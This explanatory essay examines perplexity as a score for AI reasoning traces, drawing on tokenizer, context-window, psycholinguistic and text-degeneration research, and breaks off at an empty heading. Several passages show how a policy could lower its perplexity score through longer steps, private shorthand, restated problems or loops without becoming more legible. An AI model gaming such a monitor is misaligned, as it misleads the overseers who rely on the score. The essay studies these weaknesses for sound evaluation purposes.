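Most tokenizers attach the space between two words to the start of the second word. A model therefore doesn't predict that a word has ended until it predicts the next one, and some of the surprisal is assigned to the wrong word. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) illustrates this with "I was a matron in France" and "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron", so "matron" can never be more probable than "mat", even where it is clearly the better word. After "mat", the model gives "ron" a high probability, so in the second sentence "in" receives surprisal that should belong to "mat".

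Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, independently derived much the same correction as Oh and Schuler. It multiplies a word's probability by the probability that a new word starts after it, and divides by the probability that a new word starts where it does. Suppose "mat" has a probability of 0.01, a new word was practically certain to start there, and the probability that another starts after it is 0.05. The corrected probability is 0.0005, so the surprisal of "mat" rises from 4.6 to 7.6 nats, and that of the next word, "in", falls by the same 3.0 nats.

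Over a whole trace these adjustments cancel, apart from one at the end, so perplexity barely changes. They matter for finding odd words in a trace, and for studies that compare surprisal with the time people spend on each word. When Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier linguistic analyses with the correction, the measurements changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions held.

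### Short traces, long traces and context windows

Average surprisal over few tokens is noisy. If surprisal had a standard deviation of 2 nats and tokens were independent, the standard error would be 0.4 nats for 25 tokens and 0.02 nats for 10,000. These errors correspond to about 50 per cent and 2 per cent in perplexity. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real errors are probably larger.

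Short texts also tend to have higher perplexity, because a larger share of their tokens has little context. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reports a perplexity of 17.21 for a short, meaningful sentence. Adding a long string of nonsense words in front of it lowered the perplexity to 5.85.

Reasoning traces show the same trend. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found that tokens near the end were more probable than tokens near the start in traces from each of four models. Suppose surprisal averages 1.5 nats over the first 1,000 tokens and 0.8 after that. A 2,000-token trace then has a perplexity of 3.2 and a 10,000-token trace 2.4, though the two are equally predictable at every position they share. If training makes traces longer, perplexity can fall for this reason alone. Comparing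 only the first 2,000 tokens of each trace removes the effect but misses anything strange later on. Comparing surprisal position by position also removes it, while keeping the later text.

Traces of tens of thousands of tokens may also exceed the reference model's context window, the number of tokens it can process at once. One can cut the trace off, but *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) warns that this biases comparisons between models with different windows. One can also split the trace into separate blocks. In an example from *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a 4,500-token document needs three blocks to fit a 2,048-token window. The second and third blocks start with almost no context, which raises perplexity. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) calls this effect the early token curse.

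A sliding window reduces the number of tokens scored with little context. The window moves forward by a fixed number of tokens, called the stride, and the program keeps only the scores of the new tokens at the end. With a window of L tokens and a stride of S, the smallest context after the first window is L − S + 1 tokens, according to *Shortformer* (2020). A shorter stride gives more context but needs more passes through the model.

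*Parameter Golf* (2026), about a contest to build small language models, reports that evaluating the same model with a sliding window of stride 64 instead of separate 1,024-token blocks lowered the score by 0.032 bits per byte, but took 16 times as many passes. For a text with four bytes per token, a drop of that size would lower perplexity by about 8 per cent. The stride can also change the size of the gap between two models. *General-purpose, long-context autoregressive modeling with Perceiver AR* (2022) tested models on 100 books, and a model with a 16,384-token window beat one with a 1,024-token window by 0.8 in perplexity at a stride of 1,024, but by only 0.26 at a stride of 16.

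For a reference with a 4,096-token window, a 3,000-token trace fits whole and a 30,000-token trace needs eight blocks. In seven of those, the reference has no access to the problem or to anything the policy defined in earlier blocks, so the long trace will have higher perplexity regardless of its wording. Moving the window forward 1,024 tokens at a time would give every token after the first window at least 3,073 tokens of context, for about four times the computation. The problem can also be repeated at the start of every window. It is simpler to use a reference whose window holds the longest trace.

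### Longer steps get better scores

Even with a single tokenizer and a large enough window, the average depends on how a trace is divided into sentences. Wang and colleagues discovered this while studying how to select training data. Developers often train a small model on worked solutions from stronger models. Some pick the solutions to which the small model already assigns the highest probability, on the theory that these are the most natural for it to learn from.

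Wang and colleagues had four reasoning models (QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and gpt-oss-120b) each write five solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems, 16,000 in all. They scored the solutions with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, and compared four rules for keeping five of the 20 solutions to each problem: highest average log-probability, lowest perplexity (which should be equivalent), lowest entropy, and a local score that rates each step using only nearby context. All four rules favoured traces with longer steps, a step being roughly a sentence. Steps in the rejected traces averaged about 30 tokens. The pattern remained when the traces were split at blank lines or with a standard language toolkit.

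They trace the preference to the first token of each step, which is hard to predict because a new step can go in many directions. The average log-probability of a trace is a weighted mix:

average = share of first tokens × their average + share of other tokens × their average

The first token of a step is improbable, and it has less weight in the average when the step is longer. Suppose the first token has a log-probability of −6.3 and every other token −0.5. A step of 8 tokens totals −9.8 and averages −1.23 per token. A step of 60 tokens totals −35.8 and averages −0.60. A trace made of the short steps has a perplexity of 3.4 and one made of the long steps has a perplexity of 1.8, so a policy could nearly halve its perplexity by writing longer steps.

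Long steps may also contain more predictable text, so dilution may not fully explain their higher averages. In one of the paper's examples, the eight-token step "But again, only some cases are covered" averages −2.15, while a 67-token step that also begins "But again" averages −0.41. Without their first tokens, the averages are about −1.51 and −0.33, so about two-thirds of the gap remains, though this comparison covers only two steps.

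Solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had longer steps than the others and consistently scored higher, so a rule that favours probable text mostly selects that model's solutions. This explains why the selected solutions averaged 9,800 tokens and the rejected ones 15,400, even though longer solutions scored better within each model's output.

Wang and colleagues propose two corrections. ASLEC-DROP leaves out the first token of every step and averages the rest, which in the worked example gives −0.5 for both short and long steps. ASLEC-CASL keeps the first tokens. It fits a linear regression that predicts a trace's average log-probability from the average for first tokens, the average for other tokens and the share of tokens that come first in a step, then subtracts the estimated effect of that share. With the coefficient fitted on all the traces, −0.68, this would narrow the gap in the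 worked example only from 0.63 to 0.55 nats. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that both corrections left selected and rejected traces much closer in step length.

They then trained four models on the selected traces. The corrections raised average accuracy over local scoring by 6.28 points (ASLEC-DROP) and 9.08 points (ASLEC-CASL). Those averages mix success on a single attempt with success on any of four attempts, so a single benchmark is easier to interpret. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after training on about 4,000 traces.

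| Selection rule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Highest average log-probability | 59.4 |
| Highest local score | 71.6 |
| Random | 73.2 |
| Highest score with ASLEC-DROP | 77.8 |
| Longest traces | 77.8 |
| Lowest score with ASLEC-CASL | 77.4 |
| Highest score with ASLEC-CASL | 80.0 |

Choosing traces by uncorrected log-probability was much worse than choosing them at random. After the ASLEC-CASL correction, the most probable traces beat the least probable by only 2.6 points, and even the least probable did better than a random selection. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore seems to come from removing the bias, and a smaller part from the score itself.

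The accuracy gains measure what a small model learns from a trace. Nobody in the study read the traces for clarity, and a 60-token sentence isn't necessarily easier to follow than an eight-token one. If perplexity falls during training while sentences get longer, recomputing it without the first token of each step estimates how much of the fall is due to dilution.

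## Reading experiments: does low surprisal mean easy reading?

If a change in perplexity remains after correcting for tokenizer, length and sentence breaks, the wording has probably changed. Finding out whether the new wording is easier or harder to read requires studying readers. Psycholinguists have measured reading times for decades, and they find that people spend longer on words with higher surprisal. The effect appears in many languages, but it amounts to a few milliseconds per word, and understanding an argument involves much more than reading individual words.

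### Effort as surprisal

Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, proposed that the effort a reader spends on a word is proportional to its surprisal, given the words before it. His main example was "the horse raced past the barn fell". Most people take "raced" as the main verb and expect the sentence to end at "barn". At "fell" they have to go back and find the other reading, in which the horse that fell was the one someone raced past the barn. Using a toy grammar with probabilities estimated partly from newspaper text, Hale calculated a surprisal of 5.9 bits at "fell" and no more than 1 bit at any earlier word.

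*Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2008) explains why surprisal might be the right measure of reading effort. In Levy's account, a reader considers many interpretations of an unfinished sentence, each with a probability. A new word rules some of them out, and the effort is the size of the update, measured as the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones.

If a reader is considering four interpretations with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the next word fits only the last two, the word's probability is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. After the reader sees the word, the probabilities of those two interpretations must add up to 1, so they rise to 0.75 and 0.25, five times their old values. The divergence is therefore log 5, which is also the word's surprisal, −log 0.2. Levy proves that the two quantities are equal for any set of interpretations.

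On this theory, grammar, meaning and background knowledge can make a word harder to read only by making it less probable, which is why Levy calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck". If he is right, a good enough estimate of surprisal captures everything that makes one word harder to read than another.

The probabilities in surprisal theory are the reader's own, which nobody can observe, so researchers use pretrained language models as proxies, as *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) explains. When a prediction fails, researchers can therefore blame the proxy and keep the theory. Two critiques from July 2026, *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* and *surprisal is Not a Theory*, dispute whether the theory explains anything as it stands. A score for traces depends on a narrower claim that experiments can test, that surprisal under an actual language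 model predicts how people read.

### Why the link should be logarithmic

Perplexity depends only on average surprisal, so one word with 20 bits of surprisal counts the same as ten words with 2 bits each. Reading time works the same way only if it rises linearly with surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of probability. If very surprising words take disproportionately longer to read, two texts with the same perplexity could have different reading times.

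Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, argue that a logarithmic link between a word's probability and its reading time is almost inevitable if people process words in small pieces. A listener starts work on the first half of "candy" before hearing the second half, and readers may do something similar. If each half has a probability of 0.1 when it arrives, the whole word has a probability of 0.01. Because the probabilities multiply while the processing times add, the word should take twice as much extra time as either half, as a logarithmic relation predicts. Smith and Levy also show that when a word consists of many pieces, other relations between probability and time for each piece still produce a nearly logarithmic relation for the whole word.

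In the main rival account, readers guess the next word and lose a fixed amount of time when they are wrong. Reading time would then fall linearly as the word's probability rises. A rise from 0.05 to 0.1 would save a tenth as much time as a rise from 0.5 to 1, whereas *Prediction in reading* notes that the two save the same amount under a logarithmic link. The accounts differ most for improbable words. If readers only guess, a one-in-a-thousand word is practically as hard as a one-in-a-million word, and surprisal would greatly exaggerate the difficulty of strange wording.

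### What the experiments found

In self-paced reading, a person presses a button to reveal each word, and the computer records the time between presses. In eye-tracking, the usual measure is gaze duration, the total time the eyes rest on a word before they first leave it. Short and common words are quick to read in any context, so researchers first predict reading times from features such as length and frequency. They then add surprisal, and the improvement in the predictions is the language model's fit to reading times. Researchers often include the surprisal of the preceding words too, because a difficult word can slow the reader down on the next one.

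Smith and Levy tracked the eyes of ten people as they read about 51,500 words of British newspaper text, and had 35 students read shorter passages of American English by pressing a button. They calculated surprisal with a trigram model, which predicts each word mainly from the two before it. In both datasets, reading time rose in a straight line with surprisal, from nearly certain words to one-in-a-million words. The slope was about 3.75 milliseconds per bit, so a one-in-a-million word took about 75 milliseconds longer to read than a perfectly predictable one.

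Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, tested whether this holds beyond English. Between 29 and 54 native speakers of each language read translations of the same 12 encyclopedia-style articles. Surprisal from a multilingual model improved predictions of gaze duration in all eleven languages, which included Finnish, Hebrew, Korean and Turkish. Each extra bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 milliseconds to gaze duration on the word itself and up to 2 milliseconds on the next word. Nonlinear models of the relationship between surprisal and gaze duration fitted no better than linear ones.

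The largest of these analyses, *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024), combines six English datasets totaling over 2.2 million data points. It compares several functions relating word predictability to reading time, testing each on held-out data. A linear function of surprisal predicted reading time best overall, and a linear function of probability did worse than every model based on surprisal.

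*Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic* (Brothers and Kuperberg, 2021) instead reported a linear link between a word's probability and its reading time, based on a self-paced reading study with carefully controlled sentences. That result now looks doubtful. When Shain and colleagues reanalysed the data using GPT-2's probabilities, a logarithmic link fitted better. *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic, Not Linear* (Buggy and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same materials, using eye-tracking, and also found a logarithmic link.

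The evidence therefore supports averaging surprisal, at least for ordinary prose. But it also implies that large differences in perplexity change reading time only slightly. *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2021) reports 1.3 tokens per word and an average gaze duration of 227 milliseconds for the newspaper corpus that Smith and Levy used. Doubling the perplexity adds one bit per token, or 1.3 bits per word. At the rates that Wilcox and colleagues found, this would add between 3 and 8 milliseconds per word, or roughly 1 to 3 per cent, so a thousand-word trace would take a few seconds longer to read.

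### Better predictors can be worse models of readers

Until about 2021, most studies found that language models with lower perplexity also fitted reading times better, which suggested that the newest model would be the best proxy for a reader. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse. They compared 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on self-paced reading of stories and eye-tracked reading of newspapers. In every family, each increase in size made the fit worse. The larger models predicted too little slowing at adjectives and nouns, particularly names.

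Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, traced most of larger models' worse fit to reading times to rare words. They used four model families and four reading datasets, and divided the words into fifths by frequency. Model size worsened the fit most in the rarest fifth, where large models predicted words much better than people seem to. They also followed one family through training. Fit improved for about the first 1,000 steps, then worsened as the models went on learning rare words, and it worsened faster in larger models. Those 1,000 steps cover about two billion tokens, which is also where *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023) had found a peak in fit.

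A peak would explain the earlier results, because improving a weak model makes it a better proxy for readers until it starts to predict words better than they do. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives this explanation, with the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". "Tupelo" is predictable only to someone who knows where Presley was born. A large model encodes this fact and many others. Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion words, while an English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million by the age of 12.

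A large reference model can assign low perplexity to a reasoning trace that a lay reader would find difficult. Suppose a trace solves a number theory problem "by Vieta jumping" without explaining that proof technique. A model trained on many olympiad solutions may assign the phrase high probability there, but a reader who has never heard of the technique can't follow the step. A smaller model's surprisal may match that reader's surprise better, though fit to readers is only one consideration in choosing a reference model.

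The right model also depends on who is reading. Oh and Linzen describe work by Škrjanec and Demberg in which some extra training on biology and physics textbooks improved a model's fit to experts in those fields, but too much made the fit worse. A single perplexity score therefore can't represent how hard a trace is for both a mathematician and a member of the public.

Large models' surprisals still predict reading times, but less well than smaller models' do. In the analysis by Shain and colleagues, GPT-3's surprisals improved the predictions, but those from the smallest GPT-2 model, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters, improved them significantly more. GPT-3's surprisals also had a differently shaped relationship to reading time, which a squared term fitted better than a straight line, so a few very surprising words added more reading time than the average surprisal would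 suggest. Shain and colleagues suspect that this shape reflects a flaw in GPT-3's estimates, partly because GPT-3 may have trained on the test passages. Even if they are right, averaging a large reference model's surprisals over a trace would understate the effect of very surprising words.

It is less clear whether a more limited memory would make models more like readers. Most current language models are transformers, which have full access to every earlier word in their context window. Oh and Linzen cite several studies in which a bias towards recent words, or a shorter context, improved the fit to reading times. But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that making memory of earlier words fade worsened the fit on two of the standard datasets. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026)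 reports that the best fit comes from models whose predictions resemble those from counts of short word sequences. That is a good reason to use simple models to predict reading speed, but they can't detect whether a trace stays coherent from one paragraph to the next.

Kuribayashi and colleagues found early evidence that a language model with lower perplexity need not be a better fit to how people read. They trained 111 models in English and 111 in Japanese, varying the design, the amount of data and the length of training. In English, lower perplexity went with better fit, with a rank correlation of −0.87 between perplexity and fit. In Japanese, this held only for models with perplexities above 400. Below that, the correlation was +0.53, so models that predicted the text better tended to be worse at predicting how people read it. The Japanese model that fit best was trained on a tenth of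 the data, and its training was stopped early.

The Japanese data were limited to about 6,000 usable reading times, compared with 215,000 in English, and each measurement covered a phrase instead of a word. Surprisal from every Japanese model still improved the reading-time predictions, which is consistent with surprisal theory. The reversal in Japanese looked like a difference between languages at the time, but it looks less exceptional now that large English models show a similar one. However, Kuribayashi and colleagues attributed the Japanese result to how difficulty is spread within Japanese sentences, and the later English studies don't test that explanation.

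### Sentences that are harder than their surprisal

Sentences like the one about the horse are called garden-path sentences, because they lead the reader towards the wrong structure. Surprisal theory began with them, but they are now the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with it. Language models assign higher surprisal to the word that reveals the correct structure, but the increase is far too small to account for how much people slow down.

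Van Schijndel and Linzen found in 2021 that surprisal predicts much too small a slowdown on garden-path sentences. They estimated how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds when people read ordinary sentences, then used that rate to predict the slowdown on garden-path sentences. If surprisal fully explained difficulty, the prediction would have matched the real slowdown. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) uses the same method. In 2024, Huang and colleagues ran a larger benchmark and found no evidence that language model surprisal explains the difficulty of these sentences.

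Oh and Linzen suggest that models have enough memory to keep several sentence structures at once, so the correct one has lower surprisal for a model than for a person who has settled on another. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* tests a version of this idea with models that build explicit sentence structures and let researchers control how many are kept. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* cites an existence proof that surprisal from some neural language models can explain garden-path effects. That would support surprisal theory but would not make reference-model perplexity a better measure, because an off-the-shelf reference model would still understate the difficulty.

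Sentences with deeply nested clauses show a similar gap. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", people struggle to work out who ate the malt. Oh and Linzen report that language models' probabilities fail to predict how much people slow down at the main verb. No word is rare, and the difficulty comes from remembering three nouns and matching each to its verb. When researchers reduced a model's access to the common words that people tend to forget, its predictions came closer to human reading times.

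Garden paths and triple nesting are rare in ordinary writing, so they have little effect on results from newspapers and stories. They may matter more in text that nobody edited for a reader. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found that recent models' prose overuses several constructions known to be hard to process, though they analysed texts and did not test readers. When difficulty comes from structure or memory, perplexity will tend to underestimate how hard a text is to read.

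### From milliseconds per word to following an argument

None of these reading studies used reasoning traces, and none related the perplexity of a whole text to how well people understood it or how readable they found it. They support using perplexity to score traces only if their results carry over to different text and a different kind of difficulty.

The texts used in these experiments are a problem because they contain barely any mathematics. Participants mostly read newspapers, stories, encyclopedia-style articles and, in one dataset, an Agatha Christie novel. Researchers also discard words that are awkward to analyse. Smith and Levy left out any word that contained a numeral, touched punctuation, or came right after a word that did, as well as words at the start or end of a line. Under those rules, their eye-tracking analysis would have kept only the word "not" from "So 17 times 23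 is 391, and 391 is not prime." Kuribayashi and colleagues used similar exclusions. The rate of 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit therefore comes from data that leave out most of what a mathematical trace contains.

A larger problem is that these experiments use comprehension questions mainly to check that people were paying attention. Smith and Levy excluded three participants whose answers were no better than guessing, and Oh and colleagues dropped readers of the stories who answered fewer than four questions correctly. The results therefore describe people who at least roughly understood simple texts. They can't show whether surprisal predicts when a reader will fail to follow a text, because the analysis excludes the people who most clearly failed to.

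A text can also be quick to read but hard to check. For example, a trace might contain the sentence "391 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13, so it is prime." The words are ordinary and the statement about divisibility is true, but the conclusion is false because 391 is 17 times 23. To catch the error, a reader has to know that the search must continue up to the square root of 391, about 19.8, and notice that 17 and 19 are missing. A reading experiment would count the sentence as easy for someone who read it in four seconds and believed it. A capable reference model might have assigned a high probability to 17 appearing in the list, but its absence would raise the surprisal of only one or two tokens among thousands.

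Surprisal measures only how predictable the written words are. When a trace skips a step, the reader has to reconstruct it, which may take minutes. That effort isn't tied to any particular word, and the next sentence may have low surprisal under a model trained on many proofs that omit the same step.

A related difficulty arises over longer distances, because people forget text that is still in the model's window. A trace might define "case B2" near the beginning and refer to it 6,000 tokens later. A reference model with a long enough window can use the definition to predict the label, but a person has probably forgotten it and must scroll back. Oh and Linzen describe experiments with repeated passages in which models gave the second copy probabilities close to one. People predicted the repeated words less accurately than the models did, and they sped up less than they would have if they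 had remembered the text word for word.

The same effect could lower the surprisal of private shorthand. The first time a policy uses an invented abbreviation, the reference model assigns it high surprisal. After twenty uses, the model can copy the pattern and assigns the abbreviation low surprisal, so the trace's average surprisal falls as the trace gets longer. But a reader who never worked out what the abbreviation means still doesn't understand it at the twentieth use.

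Even reading time is a poor guide when text length can change. The following invented comparison between two versions of the same argument is based on a reading time of 200 milliseconds per word plus 4 milliseconds per bit of surprisal.

| Version | Words | Bits per word | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 100 | 6 | 22.4 seconds |
| Shorthand | 40 | 12 | 9.9 seconds |

The shorthand has twice the surprisal per word but takes less than half the time to read. Perplexity would probably rank the full sentences as easier, while total reading time would favor the shorthand. Perplexity's ranking is more sensible here, but the reading experiments don't explain why, since shorthand is hard mostly because readers have to fill in what it leaves out.

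Researchers distinguish effort during reading from the judgements people make afterwards, and Shain and colleagues describe the relationship between the two as poorly understood. They note that the two seemed to differ in an earlier study, where the strongest evidence that very surprising words have a disproportionately large effect came from people's ratings of how acceptable sentences were. The evidence from reading times was less clear. If the same is true of ratings of traces, a few baffling phrases could lower a trace's ratings a lot while barely changing its perplexity.

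A direct test would have people read traces from several training checkpoints, some with planted errors. It would compare each trace's perplexity with how many errors readers find and how well they can explain the argument afterwards. It would also need to record what readers already know. Oh and Linzen recommend pairing reading times with a questionnaire about background knowledge, and using texts that make people recall something from much earlier, such as a short list or a character's name. The equivalent in a trace would be a definition that the argument needs again thousands of tokens later.

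## Repetitive text and human judgements of quality

A trace that repeats one sentence 200 times is easy to read and has a perplexity close to 1, but it gives a monitor no new information after the first copy. People rate the quality of text more highly as its surprisal falls, but only up to a point. The most predictable text is mostly repetition, and people rate it badly.

### Why a loop scores well

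Language models copy from their context. A model gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone, because "oranges" has already followed those words once. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how fast this effect grows with repetition. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and fed the repeated text to a model with 750 million parameters.

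More than 90 per cent of the tokens had a higher probability in the second copy than in the first. Further copies raised the probabilities until they levelled off. The probabilities rose faster and levelled off higher for real sentences than for random strings, but they rose for random strings too, so repetition also makes gibberish look more natural.

Suppose a ten-token sentence has a surprisal of 30 nats the first time and almost none by the fifth copy. The figures are invented.

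| Copy | Surprisal of this copy (nats) | Average per token so far | Perplexity so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.90 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.37 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 1.3 |

The running average drops steeply over the first few copies and then flattens out. Each copy after the fifth adds almost nothing to the total, so the average falls mainly because the same 42 nats are spread over more tokens. It approaches 0.03 nats per token, a perplexity of 1.03.

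The same thing happens on a larger scale when a trace ends in a loop. Suppose a policy writes 4,000 tokens of ordinary working with an average surprisal of 0.8 nats, which is a perplexity of 2.23. It then repeats itself until the trace reaches a limit of 32,000 tokens. If the repeated tokens average 0.03 nats, the whole trace has a perplexity of 1.13.

### The first experiments on generated text

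Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed how much the most probable text differs from human writing. They gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable one it finds. The other methods pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, usually after excluding unlikely ones. Top-40 sampling keeps the 40 most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95 per cent.

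The table shows the perplexity of each set of texts under GPT-2 itself and the share of texts that ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ended in a loop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66 |
| Top-40 sampling, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86 |
| Top-40 sampling | 6.88 | 0.78 |
| People | 12.38 | 0.28 |
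| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22 |

Greedy decoding produced text with far lower perplexity than human writing, but the text tended to loop, so lower perplexity does not necessarily mean better writing. Text from unrestricted sampling looped even less than human text but was often incoherent, and one sample included an invented word, "umidauda", apparently for a kind of bird. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text.

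They also had people judge how typical the texts seemed, with 20 judgements for each of 200 texts per method. They then used a classifier to distinguish human from machine text based on these judgements and the model's probabilities. Of the methods they tested this way, nucleus sampling produced the text that was hardest to distinguish from human writing, and top-40 sampling at temperature 0.7 produced the easiest. But this is weak evidence about what people like, because the classifier could also identify machine text by its unusually low perplexity.

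### Ratings rise with likelihood, then fall

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) compared likelihood directly with human ratings. Crowdworkers read the first 20 words of a news article or similar text, followed by a 30-token continuation, and labelled the continuation "High Quality", "Decent", "Passable", "Bad" or "Terrible". The 100 continuations covered a wide range of probabilities under the model.

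Average quality rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and fell beyond that. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap. With natural logarithms, the turning point is 1.94 nats per token, a perplexity of about 6.9. That figure comes from one model and short continuations, so it can't serve as a target for reasoning traces.

One of their examples begins with a complaint about a company's phone menu. A sensible continuation has a log-probability of −86, or a perplexity of about 18, and gibberish has a perplexity of about 2,000. A continuation that mostly copies the complaint word for word has a perplexity of 2.2. A reasoning trace can lower its perplexity in the same way by restating the problem, if the reference model has the problem in its context.

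Likelihood also didn't capture much of what the raters cared about. In another experiment, they compared pairs of continuations that had the same total probability and would have had identical perplexities. Raters clearly preferred text sampled at temperature 0.7 to text from unrestricted sampling. Raters often disagreed, though. When five people compared the same continuations, their agreement was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the curve describes average preferences better than it predicts any one person's rating.

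Meister and colleagues tested their proposal that text seems human when its surprisal is near the entropy of natural language. They used several methods to generate text from two models, one that writes stories and one that summarises news. Five people rated each text from 0 to 7, judging stories on fluency and naturalness, and summaries on overall quality and accuracy. For every prompt, the researchers estimated the model's entropy from 100 samples.

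Texts whose surprisal was within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly higher ratings than texts outside that range, and the worst-rated texts tended to have much lower surprisal. Human-written texts ranked first or tied for first in 63 per cent of cases, and their surprisal also clustered around the entropy. Fewer than 5 per cent of the texts had surprisal above the range, so the results strongly suggest that very predictable text is bad but provide little evidence about very surprising text.

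These ratings are evidence about whether text reads well and resembles human writing. The raters didn't have to follow a long argument or find a mistake in one, so their ratings can't show how much repetition a useful trace may contain.

### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models can loop far more than the chat models they come from. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) had open models solve problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if some 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its solutions) looped in 76 per cent of responses at 1.5 billion parameters and 37 per cent at 32 billion, while QwQ-32B looped in 4 per cent. The models looped much less at higher temperatures.

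The small model OpenThinker3-1.5B had to work out a probability about six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating the rule about alphabetical order until it wrote nothing else. Phi-4-reasoning often looped after finding an answer, repeating a sentence about producing the answer in plain text. The difference matters for monitoring, but both kinds of loop lower perplexity in the same way.

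Loops are also common when a model runs out of tokens before answering. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, gave seven fairly small open models programming tasks and a limit of 32,000 tokens. Of the traces that reached the limit without an answer, 94 per cent contained a sustained loop. Long traces are not necessarily degenerate, though, since 99 per cent of those that passed 16,000 tokens but still led to an answer contained no such loop.

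Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built 700 tasks, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, to provoke loops. All kinds of models got stuck repeating digits, but loops of whole statements occurred mostly in reasoning models. Qwen3-8B produced statement loops on 10.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 1.7 per cent for its base model. On AIME 2025, under the same sampling settings, the open reasoning models looped on at most 10 per cent of problems. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5 per cent of the tasks designed to provoke loops and on none of the AIME problems.

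Sampling at a higher temperature is less effective against models that keep returning to the same dead end. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) looked at how often models resumed from a point they had already found to be wrong in failed AIME traces. For the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, the share was 83 per cent with greedy decoding and still 48 per cent with nucleus sampling. In tests of AI agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the wording of consecutive reasoning steps overlapped by more than 75 per cent in 55.3 per cent of one model's samples, but in only 3.6 per cent of another's.

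Repeated self-checking is harder to judge, because checking is part of a trace's purpose. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites an analysis in which checks that merely confirmed earlier work rarely caught errors, and suppressing them saved 20.3 per cent of tokens. *ARBOR* (2026), which classifies failures in long traces, finds that repeating an earlier step usually harms the answer less than other failures do and adds few tokens beyond the repeated step. So repetition that a reader finds tedious may be fairly harmless, unless it turns into a loop.

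*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trace in which an early "Wait" led the model to notice that it had misread the problem. A later "Wait" reopened a step that the model had already confirmed and wasted about 700 tokens. The model itself had given the later "Wait" a very low probability, but one improbable word has little effect on an average. Suppose that word has a surprisal of 6 nats under a reference model, and the next 700 tokens, which mostly repeat earlier work, have a surprisal of 0.3 nats each. The whole passage then averages 0.31 nats per token, so it improves the perplexity score of a trace that otherwise averages 0.8.

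Loops can also distort comparisons between checkpoints. Suppose 100 traces of 8,000 tokens each have a perplexity of 2.23, and at the next checkpoint ten of them turn into the 32,000-token looping trace described earlier. Averaging the log perplexities of the traces gives an overall perplexity of 2.08. Pooling all the tokens gives 1.81, because the looping traces are four times as long as the others. Either way, someone who saw only the average might conclude that the writing had improved, even though a tenth of the traces had broken down.

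### Testing the repairs

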